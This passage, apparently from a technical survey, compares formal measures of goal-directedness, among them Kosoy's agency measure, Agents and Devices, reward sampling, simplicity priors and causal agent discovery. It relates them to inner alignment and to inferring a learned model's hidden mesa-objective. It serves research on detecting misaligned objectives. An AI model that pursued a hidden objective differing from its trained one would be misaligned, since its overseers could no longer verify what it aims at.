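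One can also prove that few policies get much credit. A policy gets k bits of credit from an objective of K bits only if at most a share 2^−(K+k) of all policies do at least as well, so at most that share of policies can get k bits from that objective. In a code where no description is the beginning of another, the values of 2^−K for all objectives add up to at most 1. Summing over objectives, at most a share 2^−k of policies can get k bits from any objective at all. For 14 bits, that is at most 1 policy in 16,384, so if having an objective requires 14 bits of credit, the claim that a system has one is false of nearly all policies.

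The calculation still has a weakness. An agent that turns left at every junction is the only one with a perfect score for the objective "always turn left". If that objective takes 6 bits to describe, its credit is also 14, although it is an indicator objective and a cart with jammed steering would behave the same way. The policy is rare among random lists of turns but too simple to need a goal to explain it.

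### Kosoy's measure

Vanessa Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a plan for a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, proposes a measure that avoids this weakness by comparing the agent with random programs instead of random lists of actions. Let K(x) be the Kolmogorov complexity of x, the length of the shortest program that outputs x on some fixed universal computer. One version of the measure is

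$$g'(\pi) = \sup_{U,M}\left(\log_2 \frac{1}{\Pr_{\pi'\sim\xi}\big[\mathbb{E}_{\zeta_M\pi'}[U] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\zeta_M\pi}[U]\big]} - K(U,M)\right)$$

The supremum means the observer takes the best explanation available. U is a utility function over whole histories, and M is a universal computer that represents the agent's beliefs. The prior ζ_M gives more probability to environments with shorter programs on M. The random policy π′ is drawn from ξ, a Solomonoff prior over policies, which gives a policy with an n-bit program a probability of at least about 2^−n. If "always turn left" has a 5-bit program, its probability is at least 1/32, so its rarity contributes at most 5 bits, and the length of its objective cancels them.

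Kosoy slightly prefers another version, called the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure (ADAM), which replaces the probability with the length of the shortest program that does as well:

$$g(\pi) = \sup_{U,M}\left(\min_{\pi':\ \mathbb{E}_{\zeta_M\pi'}[U]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\zeta_M\pi}[U]} K(\pi') - K(U,M)\right)$$

The shortest such program alone contributes about 2^−K(π′) to the probability in g′, so g′ cannot exceed g by more than a constant. Whether the two always agree up to a constant is an open problem.

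An indicator objective gets no credit under either version. The policy π does as well as itself, so the first term of g is at most K(π). An objective that rewards behaving like π also takes about K(π) bits to describe, so the difference is about zero or less. The measure also penalises contrived beliefs, because K(U,M) includes the description of M. McGregor and colleagues showed that a system's behaviour can be uniquely optimal given the belief that any departure from it would end all hope of success. In general, specifying that belief means specifying the behaviour, so it takes about as many bits as the indicator objective.

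According to Kosoy, g is never much more than K(π) for a policy that a computer can run, so one can read it as the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency. Changing the fixed universal computer changes g only by a constant. The score is infinite for AIXI, an idealised agent that plans perfectly under a Solomonoff prior, because no computer program does as well. Kosoy also conjectures that a program that generates policies by tossing coins will produce an average score of at most about its own length. A proof of this would be the counterpart of the proof that few lists of turns get much credit.

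A high score does not always identify a unique objective. Kosoy originally conjectured that if the same policy is the AIXI for two utility functions, then in the neighbourhood of each history they differ only by a change of scale and an added constant. A commenter's question led her to see that this is false, because one can change a utility function after an action the policy never takes, for instance by making it zero there, without affecting which policy is best. She suggested that other versions of the conjecture might hold.

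Another commenter raised a more serious problem. If someone can write a program that searches for good policies, then that program together with U and M is itself a description of a good policy. If the search finds a policy π_U that does at least as well as π, then

$$K(\pi_U) - K(U,M) \le K(\text{search}) + \text{constant}$$

The credit from U and M therefore cannot exceed roughly the length of the search program, however hard the goal is to achieve. A few lines of code can specify a search with a huge number of steps. A mesa-optimiser consists largely of an objective and a search, so the measure could give a low score to the systems that inner alignment is about.

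Kosoy agreed that the point was important and called the version without limits on computation a toy model. A realistic version would count a program's running time as well as its length. If each doubling of the running time adds one bit, then trying all 2^20 policies in the maze adds about 20 bits, as many as listing the turns. The objection then does not affect the 14 bits of credit, unless there is a quicker method. But if the agent can consider each junction separately, it has only 40 turns to check, which adds about 5 bits. The credit would then be small unless the checking program was itself long. The corrected measure therefore depends on how hard a goal is to pursue as well as on how few policies achieve it.

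### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares goal-based explanations with mechanical ones instead of with random behaviour. A device is a system described by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent is one described by the function it optimises. Both descriptions cover only the system's behaviour, not what is inside it. A falling stone is a device, since a goal of reaching the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case because its rule and its goal are about equally simple. The network that proposed moves in the Go program AlphaGo reacts to positions without searching, but describing it as trying to win is much simpler than listing its many weights.

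The observer gives equal prior probability to the two kinds of description. Let M_g be the probability that the whole set of agent descriptions, each with its own weight, gives to the observed outputs y after inputs x. Let M_d be the same for devices. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{agent} \mid y, x) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_d(y \mid x) + M_g(y \mid x)}$$

The planner in this framework takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. If several actions are equally good, it chooses among them at random. Orseau and colleagues average over all values of ε, which gives a goal u the following probability for a path of T steps:

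$$\pi_u = \left(\prod_{\text{best actions}} \frac{1}{b_k}\right)\left(\prod_{\text{other actions}} \frac{1}{a - b_k}\right)\frac{1}{T+1}\binom{T}{T^+}^{-1}$$

Here a is the number of possible actions, b_k is the number of best actions at step k, and T⁺ is the number of steps on which the system took a best action.

Suppose a path has 20 steps, with four possible actions at each step and only one of them best. A path with no mistakes has probability 1 in 21, and a path with two mistakes has probability 1 in 35,910. Under a constant objective, all four actions are best at every step, so the objective doesn't predict which one is taken. The formula then gives any path a probability of about 1 in 23 trillion, which is lower than the 1 in 1.1 trillion from random guessing, so a constant objective gets no credit.

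In the experiments, a triangle moves around a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. The agent descriptions have four goals, one for each balloon. A device's action depends on its last action and on what is in front of it, and there are more than 10^14 such rules. The table shows the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each kind of description gives to a path, so a lower number means a better explanation.

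| Path | Device | Agent | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Changes from one balloon to another on the way | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

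The direct path to the magenta balloon favours an agent over a device by about 940 to 1. Even the slow path to the blue balloon counts as an agent's, because that balloon is hard to reach by following a simple rule. For the path that changes direction, Orseau and colleagues used agents whose probability of switching goals declines over time. Without goal switching, the agent's number is 92.1 and the path looks like a device's.

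The method has to choose between agent and device even when neither describes the system well. For the random path, it gives a 92% probability that the system is a device, but a random guess would score 138.6, which is better than either explanation. The method classifies the wall-follower as a device partly because "avoid walls" was not among the four goals.

That short list also excludes indicator objectives. Orseau and colleagues describe a more general version that allows every computable device and every computable reward function, each with weight 2^−ℓ for a description of ℓ bits. Any device then has a corresponding indicator objective that predicts the same behaviour and takes only a few more bits to describe. Conversely, a planning program can turn any goal into a device by adding a fixed number of bits to the description. If that number is 10, the odds in favour of an agent can never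 exceed about 1,000 to 1, however long the observer watches.

They propose reducing the second problem with a "speed prior", which penalises devices that take long to compute. But agent descriptions are not penalised for the computation their planning requires, so everything might then look like an agent. To counter this, they double the penalty on the length of a reward function, from 2^−ℓ to 2^−2ℓ, which gives an indicator objective much less weight than the device it copies. The factor of two is arbitrary, though, and the experiments do not test it.

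### Sampling reward functions

Xu and Rivera's measure, described earlier, does not involve looking for the best objective. For a policy π₀, it is the ratio

$$G(\pi_0) = \frac{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{random reward})}{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{random policy})}$$

The two-state world from earlier is small enough to work this out exactly. Rewards are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and random choice picks each of the four policies with probability 1/4. The table shows how often each policy is optimal, and the resulting G, when rewards depend on the state alone and when they depend on both the state and the action.

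| Policy | Optimal, state rewards | G | Optimal, state-action rewards | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 0% | 0 | 2.9% | 0.12 |
| Always switch | 0% | 0 | 29.2% | 1.17 |
| Go to A | 50% | 2 | 34.0% | 1.36 |
| Go to B | 50% | 2 | 34.0% | 1.36 |

"Always stay" has an indicator reward like every other policy, but it scores low because few rewards make it optimal. It is optimal only if the rewards for staying in the two states are nearly equal, since otherwise the agent would do better to move once to the better state. Constant rewards have no effect because the chance of drawing one is zero. The measure therefore excludes both kinds of degenerate objective without banning any reward function.

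The drawback is that the measure favours policies that suit many goals over policies that suit one simple goal. Xu and Rivera address this by also sampling sparse rewards, which are zero or nearly zero for most transitions. They treat sparsity as a form of simplicity. An indicator reward has to single out an action in every state, so sampling sparse rewards seldom produces one.

Their classifier gives an estimate of G. If half of its training policies come from random rewards and it assigns probability q to a policy having come from one, then G = q/(1 − q). In the small environments described earlier, policies looked less goal-directed the more often they stayed put, and more goal-directed the more states they kept within reach. Combining features improved accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.04. The same features were not enough to distinguish policies for sparse rewards from policies for ordinary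 random rewards.

The method did worse when transitions between states were random and unstructured. Xu and Rivera drew 10,000 reward functions and found that no optimal policy appeared more than three times. They concluded that optimal policies were spread roughly evenly, which would put G near 1 for all of them. But with 10 states and 4 actions there are 4^10 policies, about a million, so 10,000 draws would produce few repeats even if some policies were several times more likely than others.

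A test on Taxi, a standard game in which a driver delivers passengers, was inconclusive. The classifier could separate policies trained on sparse rewards from those trained on ordinary random rewards. Xu and Rivera then randomly altered policies trained on the game's real reward so that they stayed in place less often. A classifier that compared random rewards with random policies rated the altered policies as more goal-directed than the originals. Random changes should not make a policy more goal-directed, so the classifier had probably learned to treat movement as a sign of a goal.

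### When the observer must also infer the planner

Kosoy's measure, "Agents and Devices" and the sampling method all assume that a system with a goal pursues it well, apart from random mistakes. MacDermott and colleagues' score also relies on a fixed family of planners. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an observer who has to infer the planner too, and who uses only simplicity to choose among the planner-reward pairs that fit a person's behaviour.

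Their main result is that degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as any pair can be. Let π be the person's policy and (p,R) the simplest pair compatible with it. Running p on R produces π, so a program for the pair becomes a program for π with a short addition. Another short addition turns π into the indifferent planner, which returns π for any reward, and attaches the zero reward. Similar additions produce the greedy planner with the indicator reward, or the anti-greedy planner with its negative. If c is the largest number of bits that these operations add in language L, then

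$$K_L(p_\pi, 0) \le K_L(p,R) + c$$

and the same bound holds for the other two degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if c is small in it. They argue that ordinary programming languages qualify, since choosing the action with the highest reward takes little more than a loop and a comparison.

The theorem shows that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum complexity, but not that the true pair is far from it. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is and argue for this informally. A reasonable account of a person has to specify biases in detail, including why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also includes judgements that the person's behaviour does not settle, since people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and a person's view of what is rational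 can change when someone argues with them. Despite a very long search, nobody has found a simple procedure for deriving a reasonable account from behaviour.

For example, suppose a person makes 20 two-way choices, their goal takes 6 bits to describe, and a full account of their biases takes 30.

| Pair | Planner | Reward | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased planner, true goal | 30 | 6 | 36 |
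| Biased planner reversed, negative of the goal | 31 | 7 | 38 |
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 21 | 1 | 22 |
| Greedy planner, indicator reward | 3 | 21 | 24 |
| Anti-greedy planner, negative indicator reward | 4 | 22 | 26 |

A prior that halves with every extra bit of complexity favours the indifferent planner over the true pair by 2^14, or 16,384, to 1. More observation won't help, because all five pairs predict the same choices. Simplicity also barely distinguishes the true goal from its negative. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the true pair and the pair with both planner and reward reversed always differ in complexity by at most c, because reversing both is a short operation.

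They also consider several repairs. Taking account of running time does not remove the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Nor does it remove the greedy planner. The simplest version is slower because it runs the policy once for every action it compares, but a slightly longer version can recognise an indicator reward from its code and run the policy just once. Limiting only the planner's complexity leaves the greedy pair, and limiting only the reward's complexity leaves the indifferent pair. Requiring the two to be about equally complicated excludes all the standard degenerate pairs, but an observer can still meet this requirement with a degenerate pair by using the indifferent pair in half of the states and the greedy pair in the other half.

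### When the planner is fixed

Now suppose the observer knows that the planner p\* always finds the best policy, as in Hubinger and colleagues' equation for a mesa-optimiser. This rules out the indifferent and anti-greedy planners. Describing p\* takes the same number of bits for every candidate objective, so only the rewards need to be compared. In the maze with 20 junctions, the door objective takes 6 bits and the indicator objective takes 20, so the door objective is now 16,384 times as probable under the same prior.

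If an objective only had to rank the agent's policy among the best, a preference for short objectives would still favour a constant one, which takes 1 bit to describe. The observer therefore also has to measure how well each objective predicts the turns. The constant objective leaves all 20 turns undetermined, so specifying them takes another 20 bits, for a total of 21. The rarity requirement penalises the constant objective for the same reason.

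Part of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument survives. If R is any reward for which p\* produces π, then running p\* on R is one way to describe π. It follows that

$$K(R_\pi) \le K(R) + K(p^*) + \text{constant}$$

The indicator reward R_π is therefore longer than the true reward by at most about the length of the planner. The same limit applied to Kosoy's measure, because both results come from turning a goal and a search into a description of behaviour. By the theorem, the simplicity prior fails when the planner can vary, because the true pair's description must include its planner, while the indifferent pair's needs only the policy. When the planner is fixed, its length counts against no candidate, and the true objective can be shorter than R_π by as many bits as the planner is long. Counting running time can increase that margin when planning is slow.

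So the theorem shows that a simplicity condition for inner alignment depends on knowing the planner, not that such a condition must fail. A wrong assumption about the planner can lead an observer to infer the wrong objective. For example, Filan's maze program minimises the function it receives, so an observer who assumed that it maximised the function would reverse the sign of its objective. Kosoy's measure would also credit a system with the negative of its true goal if the system's search worked backwards.

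Systematic mistakes are a problem even when the sign is right. To allow for mistakes in the maze, the observer can use the formula from "Agents and Devices", adapted to two actions. It adds about 4.4 bits even to an objective that fits every turn, bringing the indicator objective to about 24.4 bits. If the agent misses the correct turn at two junctions, the formula adds about 12 bits to the door objective, for a total of 18. With five mistakes, the two totals are about equal. With six, as when the agent errs at every third junction, the door objective's total is 25.6 bits, which is more than the indicator objective's. A planner with this bias might need only a few bits to account for the mistakes, but the observer would need a reason to allow that planner and not an indifferent one.

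### The choice of language and the limits of computation

All these lengths depend on the language in which the observer writes descriptions. Lengths in any two general-purpose languages agree up to a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that someone could design a language in which the true planner and reward are written as the single symbol "0" and every other pair has an extremely long description. A language could also give the agent's exact list of 20 turns a 3-bit name. The indicator objective for that list would then have a credit of 17 bits by the first formula, more than the door objective. Armstrong and Mindermann describe the question of which languages are reasonable as a long-standing open problem.

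The constant matters less as behaviour takes more bits to describe. For a policy that takes a million bits, a 500-bit difference between two languages will rarely decide whether a 6-bit goal is better than an indicator objective, but it can easily decide between two short goals. If "door" takes 7 bits and "red" takes 5, the prior favours the red objective by 4 to 1, and another language can reverse those odds. Simplicity is therefore much better at excluding degenerate objectives than at distinguishing the base objective from a close substitute, and inner alignment requires both. Orseau and colleagues note that the prior's influence on predictions fades quickly as data accumulate, but more data from mazes with red doors cannot separate two goals that predict the same behaviour there.

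The exact description length also cannot be computed in general. If a program could calculate it for every string, a short program could use it to search all strings in order and print the first one whose shortest description exceeds a million bits. That short program might take only a few thousand bits, yet it would itself be a description of the string, contradicting the claim that the shortest description exceeds a million bits.

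An observer can still show that an object has a short description by producing one, but cannot in general show that no shorter one exists. This makes a high value of Kosoy's measure hard to certify, because a high value requires that no short program does as well as the policy. A list of turns that seems arbitrary might come from a small program that nobody has noticed. The expected utilities in the measure are not computable either, since they involve a Solomonoff prior.

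Comparing a policy with random lists of actions avoids some of these problems, because an observer can estimate rarity by sampling. But finding a success that occurs once in 2^20 lists takes about a million samples, and with 200 junctions, sampling would in practice never find a perfect policy. The experiments with balloons and sampled rewards use cruder measures of simplicity that a computer can compute. With four equally weighted goals, each goal takes 2 bits to describe, however natural or strange it is, and a fifth goal has no description. Sparsity counts the places that carry a reward, so adding doors to the maze makes "reach a door" more complicated, although its description in words stays the same.

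## Testing whether behaviour changes when its consequences change

Suppose the agent in the maze with 20 junctions always turns towards the nearest door. The door objective gets the same 14 bits of credit whether the agent looks for doors or replays a stored list of turns that happens to lead to them. An experimenter could tell which by swapping the left and right controls. An agent that looks for doors would start pressing the opposite buttons once it noticed the change, whereas one replaying the list would keep pressing the same buttons and turn the wrong way. Another exclusion condition therefore credits a system with a goal only if changing the effects of its actions would change how it acts.

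### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but only by accident, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

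They make this precise with a causal model, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly influences. Object-level variables represent what happens on one occasion, such as the move a mouse makes. Each has a mechanism variable, which determines how the object-level variable depends on its causes. The mechanism variable for the mouse's move is the mouse's decision rule.

In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right (D). The floor is icy, so its position (X) matches its choice only with probability p = 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. The utility (U) is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

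$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

The table shows how the better choice depends on the two mechanisms.

| p | q | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | If it chooses left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

The experimenter changes p or q over many trials, so that the mouse can learn about the change, and observes whether its decision rule changes. A change confined to one trial would give it no chance to adapt. The full procedure has four steps:

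1. Hold all variables fixed except two, change one of them, and draw an arrow if the other responds. Do this for every pair, including the mechanisms. For the mouse, this gives arrows from the mechanisms containing p and q to the decision rule.
2. For each arrow between mechanisms, check whether the response survives when the variable at its start no longer affects anything else. If the mouse's position no longer affects its chance of getting cheese, the mouse stops responding to p, so position was only a means. The cheese has no further effects to remove, so the response to q survives.
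3. Remove the effects of the mouse's own choice. The response to q should now disappear, because the choice no longer affects whether the mouse gets the cheese. A response that persisted would not be for the sake of consequences.
4. Call an arrow terminal if it passes both checks. The variable whose mechanism it starts from is a utility, and the variable whose mechanism it points to is a decision. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

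Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct decisions, utilities and agents under five assumptions. Agents must respond optimally to every change, and must break ties between equally good rules in a fixed order. The experimenter must be able to make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way. Only the mechanisms of decisions may receive terminal arrows. Finally, each agent's decisions must be connected to its own utilities and separate from those of other agents. If two agents share a utility, they violate the last assumption and the procedure merges them into one.

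This test rules out constant objectives. A mouse that valued all outcomes equally would be indifferent in every row of the table, and with a fixed way of breaking ties it would never change its choice. The test also rules out the indicator objective for a mouse that always goes right, since that mouse goes right in every row. Neither result requires measuring simplicity or barring objectives that depend on actions. However, someone who refuses to lie whatever the consequences would also count as having no goal under this test.

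### A bottle cap, a thermostat and a lookup table

A bottle cap is not an agent, because it would not change its shape if the neck of the bottle were wider. A designer who knew about the wider neck would have made a wider cap. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a thermostat connected to a heater that somebody has altered to cool the room. The existing thermostat would still turn the heater on when the room was cold, but designers who knew about the alteration would have built a different thermostat. The thermostat alone is therefore not an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is. Hubinger and colleagues similarly identify the bottle cap's designer as the optimiser.

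The stored list of turns in the maze also fails this test. It may produce the same path as an agent that looks for doors, but the path stays the same when the controls change. Kenton and colleagues criticise the method of Orseau and colleagues on this point, because it considers only what a system actually does and so can misclassify accidental success as agency. They also note that compression is of little use when a system has few options. A single choice between left and right takes one bit to record, and no description of a goal will be much shorter, but a test can still show that the mouse would choose differently if the consequences changed.

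### Networks with frozen weights

Engineers usually stop changing a network's weights when training ends. Kenton and colleagues observe that most reinforcement learning agents would follow a different policy only if someone retrained them in a different environment. They conclude that the training process is an agent but the learned policy, in general, is not. *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents*, a post on LessWrong, likewise recommends calling the trained network a "policy", which leaves open whether it is an agent.

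This conclusion is a problem for inner alignment. In the example of the button and the lamp, one model values button presses and another values lamplight, and both press equally often. The second step of the procedure seems well suited to telling them apart. The experimenter cuts the wire between the button and the lamp and checks whether the pressing continues.

Suppose the engineers retrain the model after cutting the wire. Pressing the button no longer earns a reward, so training produces a model that does not press it, whichever objective the original model had. The experiment correctly identifies the lamp as the utility of the training process, which is the base objective. We learn nothing about the mesa-objective, because retraining has replaced the original model.

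To test the model itself, the experimenter has to cut the wire after training, keep the weights fixed, and let the model observe that the lamp stays dark. If it stops pressing and looks for another switch, its objective is probably the light. If it keeps pressing, its objective may be to press the button, or it may just be repeating a habit. To distinguish these, the experimenter can move the button and see whether the model adapts by finding and pressing it again or keeps pushing at the empty wall.

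A system can adapt in this way even when its weights are frozen. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. Its second choice depends on what happened after the first, so its policy adapts to the rewards even though nobody edits the program. A network with memory can do the same within an episode.

The two-state world shows how much this matters. The agent starts in A and gets a reward of 1 for every step that ends in A, with a discount factor of 0.9. The buttons are swapped, so "stay" moves the agent and "switch" keeps it in place. The table compares three agents that, with the normal buttons, would all go to A and remain there.

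| Agent | What it does with swapped buttons | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Knows about the swap | Presses "switch" and remains in A | 10 |
| Swaps its own responses after one surprise | Moves to B by mistake, then returns to A and remains there | 9 |
| Fixed response to each state | Moves to B and remains there | 0 |

To pass the test at run time, a learned optimiser would have to notice that its actions had new effects and choose among them by their new results, while still aiming at the same outcome. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents partly because one can tell them what has changed. An experimenter can also use the prompt to tell a language model what has changed, which makes the test easy to run. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define intention causally and use the definition to infer the intentions of language models and reinforcement learning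 agents from their behaviour.

Adapting and searching are different abilities. The second agent in the table adapts using only a rule to swap its responses after a surprise, which hardly amounts to a search. A chess program, by contrast, may search thousands of positions using built-in rules about how the pieces move. If someone changes how the knight moves and the program cannot learn this, it will keep planning with the old rules. It is an optimiser by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, but it does not adapt. A system that fails the test therefore either has no goal or could not find out what had changed.

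### What several environments reveal about a reward

If a system does adapt, its choices in several environments can also help to identify its reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* considers agents that choose better actions with higher probability, and first calculates how much one environment leaves open. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, and n remain free. The rewards f that fit a policy π are

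$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \mathcal{T}(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

where λ is the amount of randomness in the agent's choices and 𝒯(s′|s,a) is the probability of moving to state s′. The function v gives the agent's total value from each state, and any v is possible.

Adding a second environment, where the reward is the same but actions have different effects, can remove this freedom. One example uses two rewards from earlier, the indicator reward for "go to A" and the same reward with the potential added. The second reward gives 2 for "stay" and 10 for "switch" in A, and 0 for "stay" and −8 for "switch" in B. Swapping what the two buttons do does not change these numbers. The table below shows how often an agent with λ = 1 would press "stay" in A.

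| Reward | Normal buttons | Swapped buttons |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator for "go to A" | 73% | 73% |
| The same with the potential | 73% | Almost never |

With the buttons swapped, pressing "switch" keeps the agent in A, so under the second reward it earns 10 at every step, or 100 in total. Pressing "stay" takes the agent to B, and even if it returns to A at once, its total is only 83. Someone who watched only with the normal buttons could not tell the two rewards apart, but a few observations with swapped buttons would be enough. Cao and colleagues prove that if two environments differ sufficiently, at most one reward, up to an added constant, explains both policies. The normal and swapped versions of the two-state world meet their condition.

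*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that a second environment does not make the reward identifiable if adding one potential in the first environment and another in the second turns the true reward into the same new reward. Cao and colleagues warn that if the environments only just meet the condition for identification, small errors in the estimated policies can lead to large errors in the reward.

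Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume instead that a human demonstrator always acts optimally and that the reward depends only on the state. They show that two such rewards lead to the same optimal behaviour in every possible task only if they differ by a constant. An observer who can choose the tasks can then find the reward by binary search.

In each task, the human can stay in the current state or leave for a reference state worth 0. The observer adds a known bonus or penalty for staying. Suppose the state is worth 0.3 to the human, but the observer knows only that its worth is between −1 and 1. With no penalty the human stays, so the state is worth at least 0. With a penalty of 0.5 the human leaves, so it is worth at most 0.5. With a penalty of 0.25 the human stays, which leaves a range of 0.25 to 0.5. Seven demonstrations are enough to bring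 the error below 0.01. Each demonstration covers every state, so the observer can search for the values of all states at once.

An earlier paper by Amin and Singh, *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives an example in which only the environment changes. Observing an agent in a new environment reveals that a state y is rewarding as well as a state x. In another environment, the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which gives the observer some information about the relative worth of the two states.

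These guarantees fail if the observer cannot choose the tasks. Amin and colleagues point out that if the same task keeps recurring, a learner can copy the human perfectly without ever identifying the reward, and is likely to err only on an unfamiliar task. An engineer who observes the maze agent only among red doors has the same problem. All these results also require a known planner, since Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a planner that perfectly maximises a reward behaves the same in every environment as one that perfectly minimises the negative of that reward.

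Even with a known planner, these methods can lead an observer to a degenerate reward. One example is a network that chooses at random with fixed probabilities in each state and never adapts. Setting v to 0 in the formula above gives the reward λ log π(a|s), which doesn't depend on the environment. This reward explains the network's behaviour in every environment, and if two of these environments differ enough, it is the only reward that does, up to a constant. It is a softened version of the indicator objective, since it just gives higher scores to the actions the network takes more often. The theorem assigns a unique reward to a system in which Kenton and colleagues would find no goal, so an observer should check for adaptation before treating an identified reward as a goal.

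### Systems that converge despite disturbance

An experimenter can also disturb a system's state, rather than change what its actions do, and see whether it recovers. Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* defines an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, its basin of attraction, and continues to do so when something disturbs it on the way.

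One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly improving an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, later steps correct the error and the answer is the same. Flint includes every number the computer can store in the basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which the program reaches its target, but this is too broad for the program he gives. From a negative number it can converge to minus the square root of 2, from 0 it does not move, and from 100 it diverges. Even for a few lines of code, the basin has to be worked out for each target.

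In the two-state world, "go to A" satisfies the definition because the agent reaches A from either state and returns if someone moves it to B. "Go to B" also satisfies it. "Always stay" fails because the agent remains wherever someone puts it, and "always switch" fails because the agent never settles in either state. Allowing rewards to depend only on states gives the same results. A network with a fixed response to each state can therefore be part of an optimising system, although it would not adapt if its buttons changed.

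Trivial targets are the first hard case for a definition of optimisation. *Defining optimization*, a page on research in agent foundations, notes that one could call the exact outcome of any process its target, much as one can find a utility function for any sequence of choices. The page says this is not a serious threat, but that a good definition should deal with it. Flint's definition does so by requiring that a system still reach its target after being disturbed. If someone moves a billiard ball while the balls are in motion, they will come to rest in different places, so their original resting places were not a target. A constant objective also fails, because its target would include every configuration, and Flint requires the target to be smaller than the basin of configurations from which the system reaches it.

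Whether a billiard table is an optimising system depends on which set of configurations the observer picks as the target. Flint claims that the table has no dimensions along which it recovers from perturbation. But if the target is "all balls at rest, wherever they are", friction brings the table there from any ordinary arrangement of moving balls, however someone pushes them.

A ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley is a simpler attractor, and Flint accepts it as a weak optimising system. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier. *Defining optimization* also counts attractors as optimisers, and reserves the term "agents" for the more interesting cases. Kenton and colleagues' procedure would exclude the ball, because the ball settles at the lowest point whether or not its position has further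 consequences.

The bottle cap fails Flint's definition for a different reason, which is that its target set is the same as its basin. The cap keeps water molecules inside the bottle, but a molecule that someone moves outside does not return. Flint does not classify Filan's liver separately. A person earning money, together with the surrounding economy, is an optimising system, but Flint thinks asking whether the liver is doing the optimising makes no more sense than asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting.

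That answer avoids an absurd conclusion about livers, but inner alignment requires an objective that belongs to the model alone, not to the model plus its surroundings. Flint does distinguish systems in which one part acts on another, such as a robot moving a vase. A tiny change to the robot's memory can give the whole system a new target, whereas no tiny change would make a ball roll to a different place. Finding such a change requires intervening on the robot's internals as well as its surroundings.

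### The choice of variables and the range of tests

The results of the causal test also depend on how the observer describes the system. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct.

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
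| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

All three descriptions are reasonable, but the thermometer is a means in the first, a decision in the second and a goal in the third. In general, if the observer leaves out the true utility, the procedure labels the causes of that utility as utilities instead. For example, if a model values lamplight but the observer did not record the lamp, the observer would conclude that the model values pressing the button.

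The number of agents can change too, depending on how detailed the model is. In one common design for reinforcement learning, a component called the critic predicts rewards, and another called the actor chooses actions based on those predictions. A detailed model contains two agents, a critic that aims to predict accurately and an actor that aims to follow the critic's advice. A coarser model contains a single agent that aims for reward. In a comment on the paper, Kenton said he expected that a simplified model would usually still contain at least one agent, but that he had no results on this.

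An experimenter needs to separate the relevant variables as well as record them. If the controls were rewired in a maze with red doors, an agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red objects would adapt in the same way.

Finally, an indicator objective can be rewritten to fit a system that adapts. If π_e is the policy that the system follows in environment e, the new objective is

$$R(e,s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi_e(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

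The system is optimal for this objective in every environment tested. The identifiability theorems exclude the objective by requiring the reward to be the same function of states and actions in all environments. But a system that adapts at run time must have some evidence about which environment it is in. If the observer counts that evidence as part of the state, the objective can be rewritten to meet the requirement. A lookup table with a separate list of actions for each environment could also pass all the tests without having an objective.

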